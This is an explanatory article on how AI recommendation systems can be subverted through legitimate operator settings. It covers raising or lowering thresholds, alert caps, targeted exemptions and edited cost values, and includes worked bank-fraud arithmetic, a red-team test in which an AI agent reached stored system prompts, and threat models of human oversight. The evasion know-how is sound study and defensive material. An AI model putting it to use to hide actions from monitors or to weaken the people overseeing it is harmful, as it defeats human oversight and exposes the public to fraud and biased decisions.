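# Attacks on AI recommendation systems through legitimate operator settings

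## What are operator settings, and when is changing one an attack?

Recommendation systems are programs that score or rank cases and propose an action, usually to a person who makes the decision. Banks use them to flag payments that look like fraud, hospitals to find patients who may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), and tax offices to choose returns for audit. The operator, the organisation that runs the system, can normally change some of its values and texts without retraining the model. These operator settings determine, among other things, how high a score must be before the system reports a case and which people it skips. Anyone who can change them can change the advice staff receive without altering the model, its training data or the incoming cases.

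### From a case to a decision

Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, sells a sepsis model that 731 hospitals were using in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Every 15 minutes, the model takes in data on each patient and computes a score from 0 to 100. The system alerts a nurse or doctor only when a patient's score rises above a threshold the hospital has chosen. The nurse or doctor then examines the patient, orders tests or dismisses the alert.

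The path therefore has five steps: input, score, setting, recommendation, and human decision. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) presents the split between score and setting as a deliberate design, in which one fixed model can feed several decision rules and the operator can change priorities without the expense of retraining. Tag, van Berkel and colleagues (2023) point out in *DDoD* that medical software has no authority to diagnose or treat, and that the clinician makes the decision. This safeguard covers only the alerts that arrive, because a patient whose score stays under the threshold generates no recommendation for the clinician to review.

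### The kinds of setting

The threshold is the most familiar setting. The payments company Stripe scores each payment from 0 to 99 for the likelihood of a fraudulent dispute. In Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, merchants can choose one of three presets, ranging from maximum protection to maximum revenue, or set a custom blocking threshold.

An alert cap limits the number of alerts in a period, regardless of the scores. The usual reason for a cap is that an operator can buy more computing power far more easily than more human attention. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that an intensive care unit agree on an "alert budget" before anyone trains the model. In its example, a system scores patients in 20 beds six times a day, which gives 120 scores, so an alert rate of 5% produces six alerts a day. If only a fifth of those are right, staff spend most of their effort on false alerts.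 A unit that will tolerate only two alerts a day must hold the rate to about 1.7%. The unit meets this budget by setting the alert threshold, whereas a cruder cap stops sending alerts once the day's quota is full.

Exemption lists name people, accounts or categories that the system must not flag. In Stripe's *Rules reference*, "allow" rules run before "block" and "review" rules, and a payment that matches an allow rule skips the other two. One of Stripe's sample rules allows every payment under $10 regardless of risk. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* says a merchant can also exempt a customer by clicking "Add to allow list" on a legitimate payment that the system has blocked, which stops it from blocking later attempts.

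If a system ranks cases instead of applying a cutoff score, the operator may control the weights. For example, a tax office might rank returns for audit by adding points for cash income, late filing and large deductions. Doubling the points for late filing would move different taxpayers to the top. Routing settings determine who receives a report and when. A hospital can send sepsis alerts to the bedside nurse, to a rapid-response team or to a dashboard that someone reads once a shift, and it can silence repeat alerts for the same patient for several hours.

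Another setting determines whether the system advises or acts. A Stripe block rule rejects a payment with no person involved, while a review rule lets it through and queues it for a human check. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a banking example in which the service refers a case to a person when the model's confidence is below 0.5 and approves the transfer automatically when it is above 0.9. Lowering the upper threshold to 0.6 would remove people from many transfer decisions.

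Systems built on language models also have a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing written instructions to the model. For example, a clinic that uses a model to sort patients' messages might instruct it to mark any mention of chest pain as urgent. *When AI Persuades* (2026) considers a clinical support tool with centrally configured prompt templates, so one edit can reach every clinician who uses it.

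### Why operators need them

The case for letting operators adjust these values rests on four quantities. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly bad. The detection rate is the share of truly bad cases that raise an alert (medical papers say "sensitivity"). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one. From these follows the quantity that staff notice most, the share of alerts that are right:

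share of alerts right = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, of which 1,049 involved sepsis, a base rate of 3.3%. At a threshold of 25, the model had a detection rate of 62% and a false-alarm rate of 12.4%. That means roughly 650 true alerts and 3,800 false ones, so only 14.5% of alerts were right. Most were false because stays without sepsis outnumbered stays with it by about thirty to one. At a hospital with twice the base rate and the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 26% of alerts would be right.

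Sites do differ this much. For each of four US health systems, Wong and colleagues found the threshold at which Epic's model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Base rate | Threshold for 60% detection | False-alarm rate | Share of alerts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
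| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

(Base rates exclude patients whom the study could not score in time.) If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The base rate is only part of the explanation. Michigan has a higher rate of sepsis than Emory, but a smaller share of its alerts are correct because the model is worse at separating sick from healthy patients there. Each site had also tuned the model to its own past patients, so a score of 30 may not mean the same thing at the two sites.

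The best threshold also depends on staffing, even for the same model and the same people. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 people, each of whom has a 10% chance of requesting a service if left alone and a 60% chance if the system flags them. Flagging the 40 people with the highest scores produces 30 requests on average. If the service has 40 places, ten stay empty, and the best policy is to flag 60 people. If it has 10 places and fills them at random from those who ask, people with little need take places from people with great need, and the best policy is to flag only 30. In a simulation based on sepsis data from eight New York hospitals, commonly used thresholds served up to 40% fewer true cases than the best threshold. This suggests that a badly chosen threshold can waste much of a good model's benefit.

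Finally, the harm done by each kind of error varies from place to place. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that if the scores are accurate probabilities, the relative harm of the two errors determines the threshold. Suppose a missed case does nine times as much harm as a needless check. Then a check is worthwhile whenever the probability of disease exceeds 10%, because at that point the expected harm of leaving the patient alone (0.1 × 9) equals the expected harm of checking (0.9 × 1). A clinic where the check is a biopsy will have a different ratio, and so a different threshold, from one where it is a blood test.

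Removing the settings would close one route of attack, but it would also force the same threshold on hospitals as different as those in the table. The supplier could instead choose each hospital's values, but that would only move the power to change them to the supplier's staff.

### When a change becomes an attack

The US non-profit MITRE, which maintains public catalogues of attack techniques, has a general entry called *Functionality Misuse* for adversaries who use an application's legitimate capabilities to cause harm without altering its functions. MITRE rates the necessary skill as low, meaning general knowledge of how people run and configure applications. An attack on a recommendation system through operator settings can be defined more narrowly, as the use of a permitted function for a purpose that the system's rightful owner would not approve.

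Two better-known attacks work differently. In an evasion attack, the adversary crafts inputs that cause the model to make errors. For example, Hu and colleagues reversed 46.3% of a commercial model's correct decisions by editing the text or answer options it was given. In a poisoning attack, the adversary corrupts the data from which the model learns. Both have a large literature, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) has published a taxonomy of them. It lists six capabilities that an attacker on a predictive model might have, including control of the training data, the model's parameters and its source code. The list does not include control of the operator's settings, and NIST leaves conventional attacks on the surrounding platform to other catalogues.

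The closest entry in those catalogues comes from industrial control. MITRE's *Modify Alarm Settings* (2020) describes intruders who change alarm settings so that plant staff receive no warning, with recorded cases at water utilities. The mechanism is much the same in AI recommendation systems, although an industrial alarm typically monitors a physical reading such as pressure. People can find out whether a tank has overflowed without a statistical study, but they may never learn whether a payment below the threshold was fraudulent.

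Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, offer a way to include such cases in ordinary security testing. They count a system as penetrated when an adversary can feasibly induce AI behaviour that violates the system's operational objective, such as ranking security incidents correctly by severity. Using stolen credentials is one of several ways to do this. Their definition excludes ordinary error because a bad output counts as penetration only if there is an adversary with a feasible path to causing it.

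Four situations meet the definition, or come near it. An outsider may change settings with an employee's stolen login. A dishonest insider may misuse legitimate access for private ends, like an analyst who puts a friend's account on the exemption list. A supplier that installs or maintains the system may choose settings to please a third party, such as the maker of a product the system can recommend. And an organisation may misuse its own system, as when a bank caps its alerts to save on staff while assuring its regulator that it reviews everything suspicious.

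*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access or knowledge, including vendors and contractors. This covers both the supplier's staff and the dishonest analyst. It does not fit the bank, because CISA is concerned with harm to the organisation, whereas the bank's alert cap benefits the bank and harms outsiders. "Rightful owner" then needs a broader meaning, namely whoever the organisation answers to, such as a regulator, a court or a legislature. If top management ordered the change, "misconduct" is usually a better word than "attack".

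Two other situations can produce the same settings without an attack. One is honest mistuning, where someone picks a poor threshold or a series of reasonable edits adds up to a bad result. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) uses the term "prompt-rot" for when well-meaning developers modify a system's prompts over time until its behaviour goes wrong, and distinguishes this from a malign insider inserting harmful prompts. The other is an open dispute over policy. If a government announces that its tax office will audit fewer small firms, nobody has subverted the system, even if opponents think the decision is disastrous.

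To tell these situations apart, it helps to ask whether the person was authorised to make the change, why they made it, and whether they disclosed it to those entitled to know.

| Situation | Authorised? | Purpose | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a stolen login | No | The outsider's own | No |
| Dishonest insider | Yes, for the job | Private gain or grievance | No |
| Supplier serving a third party | Yes, under contract | The third party's gain | Not to the operator |
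| Organisation misusing its own system | Yes | The organisation's gain, against its duties | Not to the regulator or the public |
| Honest mistuning | Yes | The system's proper purpose | Often, though sometimes nobody records it |
| Open policy dispute | Yes | Contested | Yes |

Authorisation is the easiest of the three to check, but it excludes the least, since only the outsider fails it. Purpose matters most and is the hardest to establish. Suppose a hospital manager raises the sepsis threshold from 25 to 40 during a week when half the nurses are ill. By Chan and colleagues' reasoning, this may be the right response to the staff shortage. But if the manager's bonus depends on the number of unanswered alerts, the same change may be a way to improve that number even if it harms patients. The stored value is 40 in both cases, so the setting alone doesn't reveal the purpose. Disclosure is often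 the best available evidence of purpose, because a manager who acts for the patients has little reason to hide the change from their doctors. This evidence is still indirect, because busy people forget to report harmless changes and an organisation can announce a change that breaks the law.

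## How does changing a setting alter the recommendations?

Anyone who knows how the system scores harmless and bad cases can calculate the effect of a new threshold, whatever the motive for it. In an invented example, a bank's system screens 100,000 payments a day, of which 500 are bad, a base rate of 0.5%. Scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 0 for harmless payments and another with a mean of 2 for bad ones. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of harmless payments score between −1 and 1, and about two-thirds of bad ones between 1 and 3. Because the curves overlap, no threshold separates the two groups completely.

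If t is the threshold and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, then:

detection rate = 1 − Φ(t − 2)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

At a threshold of 2.0, the detection rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 2.275%. With 500 bad and 99,500 harmless payments, that gives 250 true alerts and 2,264 false ones. The other rows come from the same calculation at a lower and a higher threshold.

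| Threshold | Alerts per day | Bad payments caught | Bad payments missed | False alerts | Share of alerts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6,993 | 346 | 154 | 6,647 | 4.9% |
| 2.0 | 2,514 | 250 | 250 | 2,264 | 9.9% |
| 2.5 | 772 | 154 | 346 | 618 | 20.0% |

The bank has formally approved a threshold of 2.0 and employs enough staff to review 2,514 alerts a day.

### Suppression: raising the threshold

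Someone who wants fewer bad payments reviewed can raise the threshold to 2.5. Alerts then fall by 69%, and the share that are correct rises from 10% to 20%. A manager who judges the system by workload or by the share of correct alerts would see a large gain in efficiency. The system also misses 96 more bad payments a day, but this does not affect either measure because no one reviews a payment that raised no alert.

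The change is also easy to defend. Only about one in 18 of the 1,742 alerts that disappear concerned a bad payment, so whoever made the change can truthfully say that more than 94% of them were a waste of time. If each review takes ten minutes, the bank saves 290 hours of work a day.

### Flooding: lowering the threshold

Lowering the threshold to 1.5 raises the system's detection rate from 50% to 69%, which makes the change look cautious. But the system now produces 6,993 alerts, and staff can still review only 2,514 of them, or 36%. If they review alerts in random order, they catch about 36% of the 346 bad payments the system flagged, or 124, which is half as many as before.

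Reviewing alerts from the highest score down avoids this loss. The 2,514 highest-scoring alerts are the ones above 2.0, so staff catch the same 250 bad payments as before. Flooding therefore works only if staff review alerts without regard to score. Reviewing them in order of arrival is as bad as random order if bad payments arrive evenly through the day, and worse if the fraudster can send payments when the backlog is longest.

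### Alert caps

A cap on daily alerts can change the effective threshold without anyone editing it. Suppose the bank limits the system to 2,514 alerts a day, taking the highest scores first. On a normal day, this is equivalent to a threshold of 2.0. If volume doubles before a holiday, with the same proportion of bad payments, only payments scoring above about 2.30 trigger alerts. The system then catches 382 of 1,000 bad payments, instead of the 500 it would catch with a fixed threshold of 2.0. If volume falls to half the usual level, the effective threshold drops to about 1.67 and the system catches 63% of bad payments. U.S. Bank tied a similar cap to its staffing levels.

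A cap also gives outsiders some influence over the threshold. If someone sends 1,000 extra harmless payments designed to score very high, they take up 1,000 of the 2,514 places. The effective threshold for all other payments rises to about 2.22, and the system catches 206 bad payments instead of 250. This attack alters the inputs, but it works only because the operator set a cap.

The cruder kind of cap, which stops sending alerts once the day's quota is full, does more damage when combined with a low threshold. At a threshold of 1.5, the system uses up its 2,514 alerts after 36% of the day's payments. If payments arrive evenly from midnight, that happens at about 8:40 a.m., and every bad payment after that goes through without an alert.

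### Targeted exemption

Raising the threshold is a poor way to shield one particular account from alerts. If a fraudster makes ten bad payments a day, with scores that vary independently like those of any other bad payment, the chance that none of the ten raises an alert is about 0.1% at a threshold of 2.0 and only 2.5% at 2.5. Even at 4.0, which would leave the whole bank with fewer than 20 alerts a day, the fraudster has about a 20% chance of triggering at least one.

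Putting the account on the exemption list guarantees that none of the ten payments raises an alert, and it hardly changes the totals. The average number of alerts falls from 2,514 to 2,509, and the number of bad payments caught falls from 250 to 245. The daily number of alerts varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 48, so a drop of five is hard to detect by monitoring totals. By contrast, the move from 2.0 to 2.5 removes 1,742 alerts, or about 36 standard deviations.

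Exemptions for whole categories can be much larger. If the bank exempted a type of payment that made up a fifth of both harmless and fraudulent traffic, it would lose about 500 alerts and 50 catches a day. A fraudster who learned of the exemption could move all their payments into that category, and the loss would grow.

### Editing a cost instead of a threshold

Some operators enter the costs of each kind of error and let the system work out the threshold. The earlier clinical example, with its nine-to-one ratio of harms, is one instance of a general rule. Let p be the probability that a payment is bad. If review always stops a bad payment and costs nothing extra when the alert is right, flagging is cheaper than leaving the payment alone when:

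p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

To apply this to the bank, the system must convert scores into probabilities. Before it sees a score, the odds that a payment is bad are 500 to 99,500, or 1 to 199. A score of s multiplies those odds by e^(2s − 2), which is the ratio of the heights of the two curves at that score. Setting the result equal to the ratio of the two costs gives:

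threshold = 1 + ½ × ln(199 × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If a false alarm costs the bank $10 and a miss costs $270, the best threshold is 2.0. A payment with exactly that score has only a 3.6% chance of being bad, but a miss costs so much that checking is still worthwhile. (The 9.9% in the table is higher because it averages over all the alerts, including those with much higher scores.)

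Now someone changes the cost of a false alarm from $10 to $27, perhaps explaining that it should include the annoyance to customers. The threshold rises to 2.5. Cutting the cost of a miss from $270 to $100 has the same effect, because only the ratio of the two costs matters. Raising the cost of a miss to about $730 instead lowers the threshold to 1.5 and floods the staff with alarms. The threshold moves by half a point whenever the ratio is multiplied or divided by about 2.7.

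A false cost also distorts the figures the bank would use to judge the change. If a false alarm really costs $10, moving the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 increases the total cost of errors by about $9,400 a day. If the bank uses the false figure of $27, the same move appears to save about $18,600 a day. An auditor who checks whether the threshold is optimal for the stored costs will find that it is. The auditor needs evidence for the costs themselves, which may be hard to obtain for something like customer annoyance or a patient's suffering.

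### A real threshold change: UK police face searches

British police raised a threshold in 2024 and reversed the decision a month later. The people responsible for the system made both choices, so the case is a policy dispute, not an attack. The system does fully qualify as an AI recommendation system, and published error rates are available for several thresholds.

The system searches the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera or a phone, and an algorithm from the German company Cognitec returns a list of similar faces. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained user compares the faces by eye and passes any match to an investigator, who must look for other evidence before acting. The National Physical Laboratory's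 *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes two settings that control the list, the maximum number of faces and the minimum similarity score.

In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a laboratory review that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, from internal documents, that the National Police Chiefs' Council responded by ordering a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads and got the order reversed the following month.

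The National Physical Laboratory's published test used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 images. The detection rate is the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database, and the false-alarm rate is the share that returned someone when the right person was not in it.

| | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
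|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection rate, everyone** | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| **False-alarm rate, everyone** | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Men | 23.2% | 7.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Women | 41.7% | 18.7% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
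| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Aged 21–29 | 44.5% | 20.0% | 5.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Aged 42 and over | 15.7% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rows for groups give false-alarm rates. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black women is roughly a hundred times that for white women. The exact multiple is unreliable because the rate for white women is close to zero and the test included only 60 Black women. However, the laboratory found the differences by ethnicity, sex and age to be statistically significant. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 exposes many more people to false matches. The multiple falls to about five, but the gap between the two groups grows to 57 percentage points.

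A very high threshold creates a different inequality. At 0.90, no one in the test was falsely matched, but the detection rate was 97.9% for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. The middle value of 0.85 looks best in these figures. Compared with 0.80, it removes more than nine-tenths of the false alarms and lowers the detection rate by 1.6 percentage points, and the remaining differences in false alarms between groups are not statistically significant.

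A false match can make a suspect of anyone whose custody photograph is in the database. Who is at risk also depends on whom the police are looking for. The laboratory estimated the effect of searches that matched the ethnicity and sex of people arrested in England and Wales, at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men make up about 7% of those arrests but 27% of the wrong faces at the top of the list, while White men make up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong faces.

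Neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use. But the Home Office says the system returned the true match in over 99% of test searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's figures, detection reaches 99% at a threshold of about 0.80, so the police threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower, in the range where the groups differ most.

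### The arguments over the reversal

The police argue mainly that they lose leads. In the council's documents, forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". When the share of searches that produce leads falls from 56% to 14%, investigators lose three-quarters of those searches, or about 10,500 a month at the volume the Home Office reported in 2025. Some of them concern serious crimes, and investigators may never notice a suspect the system fails to suggest. The Home Office adds that a false match is only a suggestion, and that two people check it before anyone acts on it. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the council's documents.

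Critics reply that the burden falls unequally on people who have done nothing to justify suspicion. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights", and that wrong matches also waste police time. The elected commissioners who oversee police forces accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but called this "more by luck than design" (Quinn, *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*).

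The police believe that a false match does little harm because people will catch it, while the critics believe it does a great deal. The cost rule can be used to set a threshold based on either belief. But it assigns the same cost to all false alarms, so it provides no way to weigh a burden on one group against a benefit to the public as a whole.

The dispute also depends partly on how many of the lost leads were correct. The laboratory's figures suggest that most were wrong, because even a threshold of 0.90 loses only 8% of true matches. But its test photographs were in focus and generally good, although most had uncontrolled lighting. Blurred stills from security cameras may score lower even when the match is correct, so the higher threshold may have removed many true matches as well. The laboratory warns that the threshold may need tuning for image quality. The real database is also about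 a hundred times larger than the test one, so each search has more chances to find an innocent lookalike. A count of confirmed identifications before and after the change would settle much of this, but Wilding and Boffey report only the number of searches with possible matches.

By the three tests in the previous section, the reversal was authorised, its purpose was contested, and disclosure was weaker. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, learned of the bias more than a year after police chiefs did. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. This was a failure of openness in a policy dispute, and there is no sign that anyone sought private gain.

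### What has happened since

The claim that people catch the false matches is now harder to defend. On 8 January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles from where he had been, after the software wrongly matched him, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. Choudhury, who has a beard, said the suspect looked about ten years younger and had no facial hair, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Thames Valley Police conceded that the arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the technology but denied racial profiling, saying that officers had compared the images themselves. Nothing published links this arrest to the 2024 reversal, and a higher threshold might not have prevented it.

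In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know they needed further evidence before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, says in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that the inspectorate reported 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The 2024 figure was 56%, but the two percentages may measure different things, so the difference does not show that anyone has lowered the threshold further.

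Cognitec says the police are running an old version of its software. Its marketing manager told Biometric Update, in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that upgrades since version 5.5 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The Home Office chose to buy a different algorithm, which it planned to test in early 2026. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026), the Home Office said forces could start using the new algorithm in 2027 and described it as "without bias". A year earlier, it had said more precisely that police can use the algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation", so the choice of threshold may still matter after the replacement.

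The government also plans a law requiring independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using a technology. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan but asks how national technical and operational standards will emerge. Until the government answers, it is unclear who will choose the new algorithm's threshold or whether they will have to publish it.

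## Who can reach the settings, and by what routes?

An operator setting is usually a stored value, such as a threshold of 2.0 in a database, and there is often more than one way to reach it. A system's attack surface is the full set of points where someone could get in. For the settings of a recommendation system, it includes the screen where staff change them, the interface other programs use to change them, the file or database that holds them, and the supplier's maintenance connection.

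### The routes to a setting

| Route | Who normally uses it | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Control panel (a settings page, often on the web) | Managers and analysts | An employee's login |
| Management interface (lets other software read and change settings) | Other programs and the engineers who run them | A program's access key, or an interface that asks for none |
| Configuration file or database | IT administrators | Access to the server or the database |
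| Supplier's remote access | The supplier's support staff | A support login, or entry to the supplier's own network |

Each route is open to a different set of people. At the bank in the earlier example, the control panel might let only the fraud manager change the threshold. But the database administrators, who have no part in fraud work, can edit the same number directly, and perhaps a supplier's engineer with a support login can too. If the panel requires a reason for each change or rejects extreme values, a direct edit to the database may bypass those checks. To know who can change the threshold, the bank has to count everyone who can write to the stored value, including people who don't use the panel.

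Junior staff may hold rights that are more useful to an attacker than their position suggests. An analyst who reviews blocked payments may need to exempt accounts to correct the system's mistakes. An exemption also shields a fraudster better than a change to the threshold does, so a bank that closely guards its threshold but lets every analyst exempt accounts has given more people access to the more useful setting.

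A security test in February 2026 showed how an outsider can reach an AI system's settings without using the control panel. According to Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), the security firm CodeWall aimed an autonomous AI agent at Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI system, which tens of thousands of its consultants use for research and client work. The agent had no login. It found 22 points in Lilli's programming interface that didn't require one, then used a well-known type of flaw to gain full access to the live database in under two hours. The agent could have rewritten the 95 system prompts stored there, and consultants would have kept using Lilli without knowing that its instructions had changed. The test involved no malicious change, and McKinsey reported no evidence that anyone else had reached client data. Lilli gives general advice and does not score cases, but it is much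 closer to an AI recommendation system than the bank and factory equipment in the cases below.

An attacker can also get the operator's own staff to make the change. MITRE's *Data Injected During Configuration* gives the example of an intruder who wants a security system changed to a setting that would let them through. The intruder waits for a software upgrade, then plants false error messages in the logs. The administrators conclude that the current setting and the detailed logging are causing the errors, so they change the setting and reduce the logging. The intruder then stops sending false errors, which convinces the administrators that they have fixed the problem. MITRE rates this attack as unlikely and says it requires a high level of skill and either an earlier break-in or physical access.

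The same trick might be easier against a recommendation system. If an operator adjusts the system's threshold in response to complaints about false alarms, someone who can fabricate complaints has some influence over the threshold. This attack would also defeat the three tests for telling an attack from an honest change, because the person who changes the threshold has authority, means well and tells everyone about it.

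### Threat modelling

Engineers use threat modelling to find such routes before an attacker does. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps. The first is to diagram how data moves through the system, marking where someone can enter, where information leaves, what needs protection, and where the privilege boundaries are. A privilege boundary separates parts of the system with different rights. At the bank, one would separate analysts, who can view the threshold, from the manager, who can change it. The second step is to list the threats at each point on the diagram, the third is to choose countermeasures, and the fourth is to check the work for gaps.

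For the second step, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat. The definitions below paraphrase Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, and the examples apply them to the bank.

| Threat | Meaning | Example with an operator setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | An intruder logs in as the fraud manager |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | An intruder edits the threshold in the database |
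| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action | An analyst exempts a friend's account from a shared login, then denies it |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | A clerk looks up the threshold and passes it to a fraudster |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Someone lowers the threshold until reviewers cannot keep up |
| Elevation of privilege | Having rights one should not have | An analyst who may only view settings gains the right to change them |

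STRIDE works well for outsiders but less well for staff who misuse rights they properly hold. A fraud manager who raises the threshold to help an accomplice has not impersonated anyone, has authority to change the number and has gained no extra rights. If the manager openly admits making the change and claims it was to save work, repudiation does not apply either. A team that goes through the six headings could therefore miss the dishonest insider, unless it also asks what each person could do with the rights they already have.

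### A threat model of human oversight

Ditz and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, applied this method to the people who oversee AI systems. Regulators often present human oversight as a safeguard, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The researchers argue that it is also a target for attackers, because whoever controls the overseers can disable the safeguard.

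Their diagram contains the AI system, its users, the overseers, the software that supports the overseers, the overseers' superiors, and an external advisory board that issues guidelines. They identify three entry points: the users' login, the overseers' login, and the superiors' access to the oversight system. They also draw five privilege boundaries. Two separate users from the AI system and from the overseers, and three separate the overseers from the AI system, from their superiors and from the advisory board. "Privilege" here includes the right to intervene, so overseers rank above the AI system and superiors rank above overseers.

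The paper bases its list of things to protect partly on earlier research into what makes oversight effective. Overseers need to understand the system, have the power to change what it does, control their own actions, and want to do the job properly. The model therefore treats bribery and coercion as security threats, because bribery corrupts an overseer's intentions and coercion removes their control over their actions. Ditz and colleagues classify both as repudiation, which they define more broadly than Microsoft does, as performing prohibited operations in a system that may not track them. An overseer who can also edit the logs can hide what they did.

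The threat model covers operator settings only in passing. It includes overseers who may intervene by correcting the AI model's parameters, and it treats their login as a valuable target because of its extensive rights. Someone who stole that login, or bribed its owner, could presumably change a threshold. But the threat model does not list the settings among the things to protect, and none of its entry points corresponds to a configuration file, a management interface or a supplier's maintenance connection. It includes the supply chain only as a way to poison the training data or alter the AI model itself.

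The paper's worked example, an AI system that suggests diagnoses from retinal scans in an eye clinic, has the same gap. Its attackers send doctors a fake email from the IT department, wear special contact lenses to confuse the AI, and plug a malicious USB device into a computer in the consulting room. None of them changes how confident the system must be before it reports a disease. The clinic's business director has authority over the doctors in the example, but the paper's list of threats includes superiors only as people whose identity an attacker might steal. The threat model doesn't cover an organisation that misuses its own system, like the bank that caps its alerts to save on staff.

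The omission is partly deliberate, since Ditz and colleagues offer a general starting point and expect each operator to add details of its own software. Their framework can also cover the missing threat. If a bank's overseers believe the threshold is 2.0 when someone has raised it to 2.5, they will take a day with few alerts as good news. They no longer understand the system they oversee, even though nobody has changed the model or approached them.

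### The Unlimited Operations card frauds

The clearest case of outsiders changing an operator's settings comes from cash machines. In what the US Secret Service calls "Unlimited Operations", criminals remove the limits on a few bank cards and then withdraw as much cash as they can. According to FFIEC's *Cyber-attacks on Financial Institutions' ATM and Card Authorization Systems*, a joint statement by US bank regulators, the criminals send emails that trick bank employees into installing malicious software. They use the software to watch how the bank operates its cash-machine control panel and to steal an employee's login, then log in as that employee and change the settings. Meanwhile, accomplices copy the cards using data stolen elsewhere and withdraw cash from many machines at once, usually over four hours to two days. The criminals may choose a weekend or holiday, when the machines hold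 more cash and fewer staff are watching. One attack took more than $40 million from 12 accounts.

The control panels, many of them web pages, set the withdrawal limit and where customers can withdraw money. They also control which fraud reports the bank receives from its service provider, how often, and which employee gets them. An intruder with the right login can therefore remove the limit and change the reports that might reveal the theft.

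The regulators do not say which attack brought in the $40 million, but the sum matches one in February 2013. In *Eight Members Of New York Cell Of Cybercrime Organization Indicted* (2013), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York describes about 36,000 withdrawals across 24 countries in roughly ten hours. The average withdrawal was about $1,100. The Bank of Muscat in Oman had issued the cards, but the hackers broke into the company that processed its card payments. The organiser, Ercan Findikoglu, later pleaded guilty to this and two smaller operations, and was sentenced to eight years in 2017. According to *Leader Of Three Worldwide Cyberattacks Sentenced To 8 Years*, from the same office, the group misused network administrators' rights at the processing companies and altered card balances to remove the limits.

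The regulators' statement and the court cases describe different routes to the same result. In the statement, the intruder uses a bank employee's login to the control panel. In the court cases, the intruder enters through a supplier, so stronger passwords at the bank would not have helped. The regulators warn that a bank that outsources its card business can still be initially liable for losses from a break-in at the processor.

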